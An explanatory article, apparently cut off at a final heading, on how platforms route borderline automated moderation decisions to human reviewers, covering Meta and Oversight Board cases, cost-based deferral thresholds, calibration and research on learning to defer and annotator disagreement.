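# Human Review of Borderline Automated Moderation Decisions

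## What is a borderline moderation decision, and how does it reach a person?

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against its rules and removing or restricting those that break them. On the largest platforms, software does most of this work because there are too many posts for people to read. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that users of Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter. Most posts are easy to judge. A post is borderline if the software's result is uncertain, if informed people disagree about it, or if the verdict depends on context the software may lack. Platforms send some borderline posts to human reviewers and let software decide the rest.

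This division of labour is fairly new. According to the digital rights group EFF, companies long relied on spam filters, lists of banned words and the automatic matching of known child abuse and terrorist images. As late as 2017, Facebook described its use of artificial intelligence against extremist posts as "fairly recent". In 2020 the pandemic sharply reduced the human workforce while social media use rose, and companies continued to rely more heavily on automation after the emergency ended. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025), a legal study of human involvement in moderation, gives two practical reasons for automating the work: the volume of posts arriving in real time, and the toll on people who must look at violent and degrading material. The argument for keeping people involved is that models handle some things badly, such as local nuances of language and culture, or material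 unlike anything in their training data.

A video from Pakistan passed through nearly every stage of such a system. On 16 May 2023, a week after the arrest of former prime minister Imran Khan, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a video on Facebook of a politician's speech to parliament. The politician said conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged" (as translated in Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech*, 2024). He likened the hangings to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrifice to calm the flooding Nile, and he included himself among the guilty. Users shared the video about 20,000 times.

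According to the Oversight Board's ruling, *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times between June and September 2023. Front-line reviewers looked at two of the resulting reports. One review found no violation, and the other found that the video broke the rule against violence and incitement. The video stayed up because the outlet's account was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain prominent accounts an extra layer of review. Specialists in policy and subject matter then decided that the post was permitted. Meta referred the case to the Board, which agreed with that decision in April 2024.

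Meta set up the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that it funds through an irrevocable trust, to review Meta's decisions on individual posts. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* explains that Meta must follow the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up, but only has to reply publicly to its broader recommendations.

The reviewers' guidelines already contained an exception for posts that raise awareness of a threat, although the public rules did not yet mention it. Review still produced two opposite verdicts. Besides the quoted sentence, the specialists considered that the outlet had posted ten minutes of the speech, had no tie to the politician and had not endorsed the message. Meta told the Oversight Board that front-line review has trouble telling a credible threat from heated rhetoric, and that its expert teams made that distinction only after escalation,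 which means sending a post from software to a person or from one reviewer to a more specialised one.

### From upload to verdict

A platform usually runs its cheapest check first, comparing a new upload with material it has already judged. Software reduces an image or video to a short digital fingerprint and looks for the same or a similar fingerprint in a matching bank, a store of known images or videos whose copies the system finds and acts on automatically. Meta fills its banks with items that reviewers have found to break the rules, so one reviewer's mistake can lead to the removal of every later copy. Some systems instead send a match to a person for confirmation, according to *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA).

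Near-copies make matching hard. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a false health headline in three versions: the original image, a screenshot of it that includes a computer's menu bar, and an almost identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. A person can tell that the screenshot should be removed and the corrected version should stay. Software that matches loosely enough to catch the screenshot may also remove the corrected version, while stricter matching may miss the screenshot.

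If nothing matches, a model scores the post. This is usually a classifier, which engineers train on many posts that people have already labelled until it can estimate which category a new post belongs to. It outputs a confidence score, which can mean either the probability that its verdict is correct or the probability that the post breaks a rule. In the second sense, a score of 0.02 indicates that the post is very likely fine, and scores towards the middle of the scale indicate doubt. The score is only as good as its calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predictions turn out true. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 posts that score 0.80 for hate speech should turn out to be hate speech.

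Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also do this job by taking the written rule and the post together and producing a verdict with reasons. In 2025 Meta was using language models to clear posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rule, which left reviewers more time for likelier violations, WYSU (2025) reported. By March 2026 the company was testing more advanced enforcement tools built on these models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says these models could explain decisions better and improve moderation in languages with little training data, but warns that they also struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

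Scoring a post and acting on it are separate steps. At Meta, one model estimates whether a post is hate speech, for example, and a different system then deletes it, demotes it so that fewer people see it, sends it to a review team or does nothing. A threshold is the score at which a system switches from one action to another. A hypothetical platform might remove posts scoring above 0.95, leave up those below 0.40 and queue everything in between for human review. It would then send a post scoring 0.94 to a reviewer but automatically remove one scoring 0.96. Where to set the thresholds depends on decision risk, the expected harm from the action the software would take on its own. That harm can be great for a politician's speech before an election, even when the model's confidence is fairly high.

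Either automatic outcome can be wrong. A false positive is a permitted post that the system treats as a violation, and a false negative is a violating post that it treats as permitted. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes one of each. A nudity classifier removed an Instagram picture that showed breast cancer symptoms, with the name of the disease in Portuguese across the top, although Meta's rules allow nudity for that purpose. Meta left up a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and included the phrase "curtains that hang themselves", after its automated systems missed the reference to suicide.

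### The review queue

Posts that the software does not decide on wait in a queue, and a person may not review all of them. Meta ranks posts by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule. It also lets software close some user reports without human involvement. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, posts that reach people go to reviewers who know the relevant language and subject, and who can escalate them to policy specialists. Reviewers who know the software's decision may accept it without enough scrutiny, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

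A fake video from Scotland shows how a contested post can miss human review. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic clip, apparently AI-generated, in which a Labour councillor seemed to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and one other person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. Both then appealed, and again nobody reviewed it. Meta examined the video only after the Oversight Board raised the case, and concluded that it broke no rule. A majority of the Board found it to be hate speech and ordered its removal in the September 2026 ruling *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, while a minority read it as an attack on the politician's supposed opinions. The post was a borderline case, but also a small one for a system that ranks by predicted harm, because it had little more than 5,000 views.

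A post likely to reach many people can get further review even after it has been cleared to stay up. Between January 2022 and July 2023, 67 users reported a documentary about child abuse in Pakistan, and Meta kept it up after both automated and human review. A separate system for posts likely to go viral then sent it to in-house staff with language and policy expertise, and after a further escalation the policy team removed it. The Oversight Board overturned the removal. Escalated posts get more time and more knowledgeable reviewers, but the decision can still be wrong.

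The reviewer is increasingly a language model. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already taken over half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta wants them to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, including final appeals over disabled accounts. Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that staff complain the new systems miss nuance, while Meta says they make 13% fewer mistakes than people. Meta's figure is an average, so it could hide a poor record on borderline posts if most of the posts were easy.

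### Why a post might need a person

The simplest reason a post is borderline is that the model can't classify it with confidence. The wording may be confusing, or the image may be of a kind that was rare in the training data, so the score falls in the middle of the range even though a competent reader would decide in seconds. One reviewer is enough for a post like this. The reviewer's decision can also be used to train the model, as it is at Meta, so that similar posts need less human review.

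Some posts instead have high annotator disagreement, which is the degree to which people who label the same post reach different verdicts. A single reviewer's answer on such a post depends partly on who was assigned it. The first two reviewers of the Pakistani video reached opposite verdicts, and a third front-line reviewer would have broken the tie without making the rule any clearer. Posts like that need a more specialised reviewer or a rule that defines what counts as a figurative threat, which the Oversight Board has repeatedly asked Meta to write. A model can still score these posts with great confidence, because its confidence doesn't measure how much people agree.

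In other cases, the deciding facts are outside the post. An insult may be bullying or a joke between friends, and the text does not describe the relationship. A racial slur may be an attack or a gesture of pride, depending on the speaker. Meta gives both as examples of posts that call for context, and says that it sometimes gives reviewers background on such words. Without that background, a person who sees only the post can hardly judge it better than the model can. In the Polish case, one useful fact was easy to find, because the user's own profile described its owner as transphobic. For the Pakistani speech, the Board consulted linguistic and cultural experts, who confirmed that politicians there commonly use such provocative language.

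These reasons often overlap. In the Pakistani case, for example, missing background information probably contributed to the disagreement. The distinction still matters because adding a reviewer helps far more when a model's confidence is low than when a reviewer lacks the facts.

### Review before and after the action

In pre-action review, a person decides before the platform removes or restricts the post. The Pakistani video went through this kind of review and stayed online throughout. In post-action review, a person decides after software has acted, usually because the user has appealed. The overturn rate is the share of contested decisions that reviewers reverse.

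A platform can move posts from review after an appeal to review before removal. After the breast cancer case, Meta improved its software's ability to pick up contextual signals, including text inside images. According to the Oversight Board, the change helped send another 2,500 items to human review over 30 days in February and March 2023. Previously, the software would have removed these items, and the users who posted them would have had to appeal. Vargas Penagos distinguishes both kinds of review from human oversight, in which people continuously monitor and influence the whole process instead of judging one outcome.

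### What small error rates do at scale

A hypothetical platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 1%, or 100,000, break its rules. If its software catches 90% of the violating posts and wrongly removes 0.1% of the other 9.9 million, it correctly removes 90,000 posts, misses 10,000, and takes down 9,900 permitted ones. About one in ten of its 99,900 removals is therefore a mistake.

Both percentages describe the same day's work. The false positive rate, 0.1%, is the share of permitted posts that the software removes. Precision, about 90% here, is the share of removals that are correct, and it is the measure Meta publishes. Real figures are close to the invented ones. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures count errors by human reviewers as well as by software.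 Meta has also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users produced in a quarter of 2025. This is compatible with a precision of about 90% because the platforms remove only a tiny part of what people post. For every 100 billion items, 0.1% would be 100 million wrongful removals, which is an upper limit rather than an estimate.

People cannot check every post. At one minute each, reading all 10 million posts on the hypothetical platform would take nearly 21,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Reading 1% would take about 208, and a platform that can staff only that many has to choose which 100,000 posts its reviewers read.

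## How does a system choose which posts to send to a person?

A system can choose which posts to send to a person by comparing the harm that leaving each post up would do on average, the harm that removing it would do, and the cost of paying someone to review it. The simpler rule of sending the posts the model is least sure about, those with scores nearest 0.5, works only if wrongly leaving a post up does as much harm as wrongly removing one.

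### The cost rule

Let p be the calibrated probability that a post breaks a rule. Let C_fn be the cost of a false negative, C_fp the cost of a false positive, and C_h the cost of a human review. Leaving the post up is a mistake only if it breaks the rule, so the expected cost is C_fn × p. Removing it is a mistake only if it is permitted, so the expected cost is C_fp × (1 − p). If the reviewer never errs, review costs C_h either way. Yadav (2026) sets out the moderation problem in these terms in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*.

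Without reviewers, the software should take whichever automatic action is cheaper. The two cost the same when p = C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp), so posts below that point stay up and posts above it come down. With reviewers, the software should escalate a post if even the cheaper automatic action costs more than C_h. Both C_fn × p and C_fp × (1 − p) must then be greater than C_h, which puts p between two thresholds:

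C_h / C_fn < p < 1 − C_h / C_fp

Suppose a platform is looking for credible threats and considers a missed threat five times as bad as a wrongful removal. It sets C_fn = 5, C_fp = 1 and C_h = 0.5. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter. The lower threshold is 0.5/5 = 0.1 and the upper one is 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5, so people review posts that score between 0.1 and 0.5. For political satire, the platform might swap the values of C_fn and C_fp because removing lawful criticism is the worse mistake. People would then review posts that score between 0.5 and 0.9. The table gives the expected costs at several scores, with C_h = 0.5 throughout.

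| Probability of a violation | Threat: leave up | Threat: remove | Threat: cheapest choice | Satire: leave up | Satire: remove | Satire: cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | leave up | 0.05 | 4.75 | leave up |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | review | 0.20 | 4.00 | leave up |
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.60 | review | 0.40 | 3.00 | leave up |
| 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.40 | remove | 0.60 | 2.00 | review |
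| 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.20 | remove | 0.80 | 1.00 | review |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.05 | remove | 0.95 | 0.25 | remove |

At a score of 0.5, where the prediction is least certain, review doesn't reduce the expected loss in either example, because the better automatic action also has an expected loss of 0.5. Review reduces the loss most where the two automatic actions have equal expected losses, which is at a score of about 0.17 for threats and about 0.83 for satire.

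Sometimes no post is worth reviewing. The better automatic action has an expected cost of at most C_fn × C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp). If a review costs more than that, as can happen when the stakes are low, the two thresholds cross and the software should decide every case. A missed violation does more harm when more people see it, so a post that is spreading fast deserves review at a lower score. If C_fn in the threat example rises from 5 to 10, the lower threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.05. A post with a small audience, such as the fake video of the Scottish councillor, needs a higher score to deserve review. Someone has to judge how much harm such a post does before the thresholds can be calculated, and Yadav calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment".

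Many platforms have a fixed number of reviewers and no obvious price per review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) addresses this case, assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad and that reviewers make no mistakes. Under these assumptions, the value of reviewing a post is the chance that the automatic verdict is wrong, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Reviewers should therefore start with the posts whose p is nearest 0.5 and work outwards until their time runs out.

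If some errors do more harm than others, the platform should rank posts by how much harm a review is expected to prevent. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that this ranking prevents the most expected harm for any fixed number of reviews, and that each extra review prevents no more than the one before. In the threat example, a post at 0.12 and a post at 0.40 tie because each has an expected harm of 0.6 if the software decides it. Ranking by closeness to 0.5 would put the post at 0.40 far ahead.

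The number of posts that reviewers get depends on how the classifier's scores are spread as well as on the thresholds. Muric and Minton simulated classifiers whose scores cluster near 0 and 1, as they do in their own record-matching software, which leaves relatively few cases in the middle. A model that gives many posts middling scores would send reviewers far more posts at the same thresholds. Sending a post to review also becomes less worthwhile as the queue fills up, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) takes into account.

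### Reviewers who make mistakes

The rule so far assumes perfect reviewers. Suppose instead that a reviewer reaches the wrong verdict with probability e, whatever the post. A wrong verdict on a violating post costs C_fn and a wrong verdict on a permitted post costs C_fp, so the full cost of a review becomes:

C_h + e × [C_fn × p + C_fp × (1 − p)]

With this correction, the range of scores worth reviewing shrinks quickly as reviewers make more errors. In the threat example, reviewers who err 10% of the time narrow it from 0.1–0.5 to about 0.13–0.29. At 20%, no scores are worth reviewing, and the platform would do better to let the software decide every post. The satire range shrinks to about 0.71–0.87 at 10% and also disappears at 20%.

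Yu and colleagues tested the correction outside moderation, on predicting which days the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. Review increases the number of correct decisions only when the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases the reviewer receives. The model was right on 93.05% of the days it escalated, so simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered the whole system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

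A moderator's average accuracy is the wrong figure to put into the formula, because the posts that reach a person are harder than most. A moderator who is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on them. The formula also assumes that human errors are unrelated to the post. If people and software tend to misjudge the same jokes and slang, review helps less than the formula suggests. Yu and colleagues simulated their reviewers and list this as a limitation.

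### The reject option and its assumptions

The cost rule is much older than social media. In 1970 C. K. Chow, who had been working on character recognition machines, published an analysis of a classifier that may decline to answer. A wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs 0, and declining, called the reject option, costs a fixed amount c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes: decline if p lies between c and 1 − c, and answer otherwise. With c = 0.2, the classifier declines between 0.2 and 0.8. This is the moderation rule with equal error costs. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that c has to be below 0.5, since otherwise guessing has a lower expected cost.

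Later researchers developed a variant called selective classification. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that a selective classifier has a limit on how often it may decline to make a prediction, whereas Chow's incurs a penalty each time it declines. The limit corresponds to a platform with a fixed number of reviewers.

Chow assumed that the probabilities were exactly known, which they rarely are. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that his rule performs poorly if the estimates are badly off and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Yadav's audit of a commercial model found large errors. When the model gave a comment a 97% probability of being toxic, an average of only 49% of human raters had called it toxic.

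An error of that size can reverse the decision. Under the satire costs, a post at 0.97 comes down automatically, at an apparent expected cost of 0.15. If the true probability is 0.49, the expected cost is 2.55 for removing the post and 0.49 for leaving it up, so it should have stayed up without review. This calculation treats the share of raters as the probability of a violation. Yadav makes the same assumption but notes that an even split among raters shows a difference in values, not a 50% chance of being objectively wrong.

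A platform can partly correct bad scores by recalibrating them, which means using labelled posts to estimate the actual probability that each score corresponds to. On a random sample of comments, recalibration reduced the average gap between the cheap model's scores and the raters' verdicts from 0.33 to 0.13. Yadav also tested 14 leading language models of 2026. Their average calibration errors ranged from 0.05 for GPT-5.6-sol to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5, although 56 comments are too few to rank the models with much confidence.

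*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) applies conformal prediction to toxic comments. This method guarantees that the labels it keeps for a post include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor. The platform sets aside some labelled posts that the model did not see in training, say 1,000. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a higher result means a larger error. For a 90% rate, the platform takes the 901st smallest result. If this is 0.7, the system keeps each label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. A new post with a 0.1 probability of violation keeps only the label "permitted", so software can act on it. A post at 0.4 keeps both labels and goes to a person.

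With two labels this again produces a range of scores for human review, but its width depends on the model's past errors and not on how serious a mistake would be. The guarantee holds only on average across all posts, including those that keep both labels and so cannot miss the correct one. If 40% of posts keep both labels, all the misses fall among the other 60%, and the software could be wrong on about 17% of the posts it decides alone. The guarantee also requires new posts to resemble the ones set aside, and a new slang term or a sudden political crisis can make them differ. Villate-Castillo and colleagues add a second prediction of how much annotators would disagree about a comment, and let moderators choose how much disagreement triggers a review.

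### Learning to defer

In Chow's analysis, declining to decide carries the same penalty in every case. But a real reviewer judges some posts better than others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training a model to account for this, an approach they called learning to defer. Their example is a skin cancer model that is poor at spotting a rare, unpigmented type and has low confidence in those cases. The reject option would send them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting that type, the model should decide despite its low confidence. It should pass on more of the cases for which the doctor has extra tests or better knowledge. Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every example.

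In moderation, the extra tests might check the user's profile or the rest of the thread. A system could learn that Urdu-speaking reviewers handle posts of Pakistani political speeches well, and send them these posts even when the model's score suggests fairly high confidence.

Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train one model both to label posts and to decide which ones to send to a reviewer. The model gets an extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary labels. During training it sees each post, the correct label and the reviewer's answer. The training procedure always rewards it for finding the correct label, and also rewards deferral on posts that the reviewer got right. In the ideal solution, the system defers whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be correct as the model's best guess. Training both tasks together also lets a small model give up some accuracy on the kinds of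 post that reviewers judge well and concentrate on those they get wrong.

How much joint training helps depends on the task. On an image-recognition test with only 2,000 training examples, it reached 70.1% accuracy. A simpler method, which estimates the reliability of the model and the reviewer separately and picks the one with the higher estimate, reached 62.3%. The difference was much smaller on a set of 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. With a simulated reviewer who was less reliable on tweets in African-American English, joint training reached 92.9% and the simpler method 92.4%. The classifier alone reached 89.5%, so adding the reviewer improved accuracy far more than switching from the simpler method to joint training.

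In the tweet experiment, Mozannar and Sontag also measured how much more often permitted tweets were wrongly flagged if they were in African-American English. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally reliable on both groups. When the simpler method combined the two, the gap grew to 0.449, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. Because a fair reviewer does not guarantee a fair result, a platform has to measure bias in the combined system.

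With several reviewers, the system can also learn which one to ask about each post. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) simulated pools in which about three-quarters of the reviewers were biased against African-American English and the rest against other tweets. A jointly trained system was more accurate than the classifier alone, both overall and for each group. Training such a system takes many reviews, because every reviewer normally has to judge every training post. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues asked at most one expert about each example and matched the standard method's accuracy with less than 40% of the queries. The experts can be people or large language models.

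A reviewer's accuracy can also change over a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the reviewer's recent decisions were correct and sends fewer cases when accuracy drops. In a hate-speech simulation, it was 0.9 to 1.35 percentage points more accurate than a system that did not account for time. However, it needs someone to check the reviewer's decisions, and if it stops sending posts to a tired reviewer, it cannot detect when that reviewer recovers.

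All of these moderation experiments used simulated reviewers, whose errors followed a formula that the researchers wrote. The experiments show that a system can learn a reviewer's strengths if those strengths follow a stable pattern. They did not test whether real moderators' errors are regular enough for this to work on a live platform.

### Predicting when a language model is wrong

A language model used as a classifier does not automatically supply one trustworthy score. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether the language model had classified a post correctly. If the predicted chance of a correct classification falls below a threshold, the post goes to a person.

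The second model uses three kinds of evidence. The first is the probabilities that the language model assigned to its possible answers, including the gap between the two most likely answers. The second is the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the language model states when asked. The third comes from two codes that the language model can return as well as "yes" and "no", one for missing evidence, such as an absent transcript, and one for an unclear policy. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending posts with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using the policy code to prompt changes to the guidelines. Removing any one kind of evidence made performance worse, and for most language models the answer probabilities mattered most.

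The researchers compared this method with simple rules that escalate a post when the answer probabilities indicate doubt. One test used about 900 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and the researchers fixed the number of wrong verdicts at 150 for every language model. For gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the reported expected cost fell from $132 with the best simple rule to $38 with the second model, and the number of escalations fell from 331 to 148. Reviewing nothing cost $127, so by these figures having no reviewers was cheaper than using the best simple rule.

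The drop in escalations is more reliable than the drop in cost. If 150 mistakes cost $127, each one costs about 85 cents. Bachar and colleagues price a review at about 0.64 of a mistake, or 54 cents, so 148 reviews alone should cost about $80. The reported total is lower because their formula subtracts the cost of each mistake a reviewer catches, even though it never added that cost. The published accuracy scores imply that the second model caught roughly 105 of the 150 mistakes and the simple rule roughly 117. Reviews and missed mistakes together then cost about $120 for the second model and more than $200 for the simple rule, against $127 for no review. By the same calculation, the second model costs more than no review for most of the other six language models in this test.

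This follows from the cost rule, under which a review that costs 64% as much as a mistake is worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. About 71% of the verdicts that the second model escalated were wrong, just enough to break even, compared with about 35% for the simple rule. If a review cost a fifth as much as a mistake, both methods would do better than no review, at roughly $63 for the second model and $84 for the simple rule.

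How heavily to weigh a mistake is debatable. Bachar and colleagues based their estimate on the customers a business would lose, and they gave the same weight to a wrongful removal as to a missed violation. A platform that considered one of these errors five times as bad as the other would need different thresholds for "yes" and "no" verdicts.

Results were mixed on a second dataset of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. With the second model, the reported cost for gpt-4o-mini fell from $37 under the best simple rule to $22, and for the larger gpt-4o from $40 to $29. Three open models, two Qwen and one Llama, gained nothing. For gemini-2.0-flash-lite, the second model cut the cost from $80 to $45, which was still more than the $42 for reviewing nothing. These figures come from the same faulty formula, so they probably make every method that uses reviewers look better than it is. For gemini-2.5-flash-lite,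 the second model was also worse than the simple rules at ranking wrong verdicts above right ones.

Some of the improvement may come from recalibration rather than the extra evidence. Bachar and colleagues trained the second model on verdicts they knew to be right or wrong, but they did not compare it with a confidence score recalibrated on the same verdicts. Yu and colleagues made that comparison across 12 classifiers in their river study. A second model with six kinds of evidence beat raw confidence on six classifiers, and recalibrated confidence also beat it on six. The two methods' average costs did not clearly differ. On the main classifier, the second model ranked errors better but had a daily cost of 0.567, against 0.416 for raw confidence. A platform should probably try recalibration first because it is simpler.

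Bachar and colleagues also tried asking the language models to reason step by step. This raised the models' confidence and made their calibration worse, so the researchers left it out of the reported results. The finding may not apply to newer models. Those tested, such as gpt-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were several generations old by late 2026, and Yadav measured some of the lowest calibration errors in newer models running at high reasoning settings. Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, a moderation vendor with a commercial interest in showing that such routing saves money, and some of them also helped create the video dataset. The team has released its code, so others can repeat the test with current models and a corrected cost formula.

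A second model trained this way learns from posts that each have one official answer, so it flags likely mistakes and may miss posts on which people disagree. Yadav found that a model can be highly confident about those posts. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) routes posts according to how several AI agents differ in their verdicts and reasons.

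## Does low model confidence pick out the posts that need human judgement?

Low model confidence picks out some of the posts that need human judgement. It usually identifies posts that the model is likely to misjudge, but it is much less reliable at finding posts that people disagree about. It also misses every mistake that the model makes with high confidence, and those mistakes are more common in posts about some groups than about others.

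### Disagreement and decision risk

Suppose 60% of users would call a certain comment toxic and 40% would not. Training datasets usually reduce such a split to a single label by majority vote. With five raters, the label would be "toxic" about 68% of the time. With 101 raters, it would be "toxic" about 98% of the time, even though users disagree just as much. A well-calibrated forecast of the 101-rater label would therefore be close to 1, giving almost no hint that 40% of users disagree with it.

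In practice, models produce extreme scores even when only a few raters voted. In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that language models were often overconfident about offensive language on which annotators disagreed. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to training on majority labels. They trained two open language models this way to detect sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, and many scores moved close to 0 or 1, even for texts that had split the raters. The researchers then rewarded the models for matching the share of raters behind each label. On offensive posts, the average gap between the Llama model's probabilities and the raters' shares fell from 0.24 to 0.17, and accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.3%. A platform can train a model to match these shares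 only if it has kept the individual votes.

Training a model to reason can make it worse at predicting where annotators will disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found this in models trained to reason towards a single checkable answer.

Decision risk depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as on raters' opinions. In the earlier threat example, where a missed violation is five times as bad as a wrongful removal, review had no benefit at a probability of 0.5 and the most benefit at about 0.17. If the share of raters who see a violation stands for that probability, review is most useful when five raters in six agree that there is no violation, and it isn't worthwhile when raters are evenly split.

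### A test on 142,658 comments

Yadav measured both quantities on Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments from English-language news sites. The dataset records what share of raters called each comment toxic. Yadav ran 142,658 comments through an unnamed commercial model for $3.80 in total. The sample deliberately included many contested comments, along with about 25,000 drawn at random.

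The first task was to find the most disputed quarter of the comments. Yadav scored each method by its AUROC, which is the probability that the method ranks a random comment from the disputed quarter higher than a random comment from the rest. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

Ranking comments by the model's low confidence scored 0.46, no better than guessing. The model gave "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a 96% probability of being toxic, but only 59% of raters called it toxic. Ranking by the low confidence of a simple word-frequency model, trained on the same comments, scored 0.70.

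The cheap model's vendor charges nothing for extra answers, so Yadav also asked six narrower questions about each comment, covering severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexual content. Yadav calls the resulting signal "spread", but it measures how close the six answers are to 50% on average, not how far apart they are. Six answers of 50% give the highest value, while three near 0% and three near 100% give almost zero. This signal scored 0.75.

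The choice of questions mattered a great deal. Yadav tried three other questions, on sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person, and they scored only 0.52. Every set of three from the original six scored higher. The model detected sarcasm in many disputed comments, but its uncertainty about sarcasm did not rise with the raters' disagreement.

### Why the order reversed for cost

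Yadav then tested how much money the same signals could save, using the costs from the threat example and assuming that the reviewer's decision is final. Yadav ranked the comments for review by each signal. Plotting the expected cost against the share of comments left to software gives a risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve summarizes performance across all possible numbers of reviews, and a smaller area is better.

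| How the system ranks comments for review | Finding disputed comments (AUROC, higher is better) | Cutting cost (area under the curve, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low raw confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Spread of six answers | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Expected decision risk, after recalibration | not reported | 0.505 |
| Closeness to 0.5, after recalibration | not reported | 0.554 |
| Random order | 0.50 | 0.546 |
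| Ideal order | not applicable | 0.417 |

Raw confidence now did best, and spread was barely better than a random order. Even so, raw confidence achieved only about a third of the improvement over a random order that an ideal order would.

According to Yadav, this worked by accident, because the model is miscalibrated. Under these costs, comments with a 17% chance of being toxic carry the most decision risk. The model's scores are so inflated that only about 24% of comments with a raw score of 0.5 are toxic, so a platform that reviews raw scores near 0.5 is reviewing comments close to the 17% point. When Yadav corrected the scores and again chose the comments nearest 0.5, the result was worse than reviewing comments in random order.

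With different losses, low confidence would no longer coincide with high decision risk. In the satire example, decision risk is highest near 0.83. If 24% of comments with a raw score of 0.5 actually break the rules, leaving one up has an expected loss of 0.24, about half that of a review. Sending these comments to review because the model has low confidence would use reviewers' time on comments that hardly need it.

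The better rule is to recalibrate the scores and rank comments by expected decision risk. This rule performed about as well as raw confidence in Yadav's test, and it adjusts when the penalties for errors change. Raw confidence beat spread in 12 of the 15 combinations of penalties that Yadav tried. Spread won in the other three, where a missed violation was only twice as bad as a wrongful removal.

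A platform that wants reviewers to prevent serious mistakes should therefore order the queue by decision risk. If it also wants them to settle questions on which its users are divided, it needs a separate signal for disagreement and probably a separate queue.

The advantage of spread over confidence varies with the comments and the model. On a smaller set of 435 comments that several models had scored, the cheap model's AUROC was 0.56 for confidence and 0.61 for spread, a much smaller gap. Using spread raised the AUROC of gpt-oss-120b, a general language model, from 0.58 to 0.66. Confidence worked better for specialist toxicity models. Google's Perspective scored 0.75 with confidence and 0.68 with spread. Perspective had trained on the same comments, which may have inflated its scores, but confidence also beat spread for a version of the Detoxify classifier that had not trained on them.

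On a second dataset, of 7,599 comments labelled for hate speech, spread scored only 0.52. Yadav argues that this is because six questions about kinds of toxicity no longer matched what the raters disagreed about. Yadav did not test whether the confidence of the 14 leading language models tracks disagreement, so we cannot draw conclusions about the best models of 2026 from this result.

### Other signs that people will disagree

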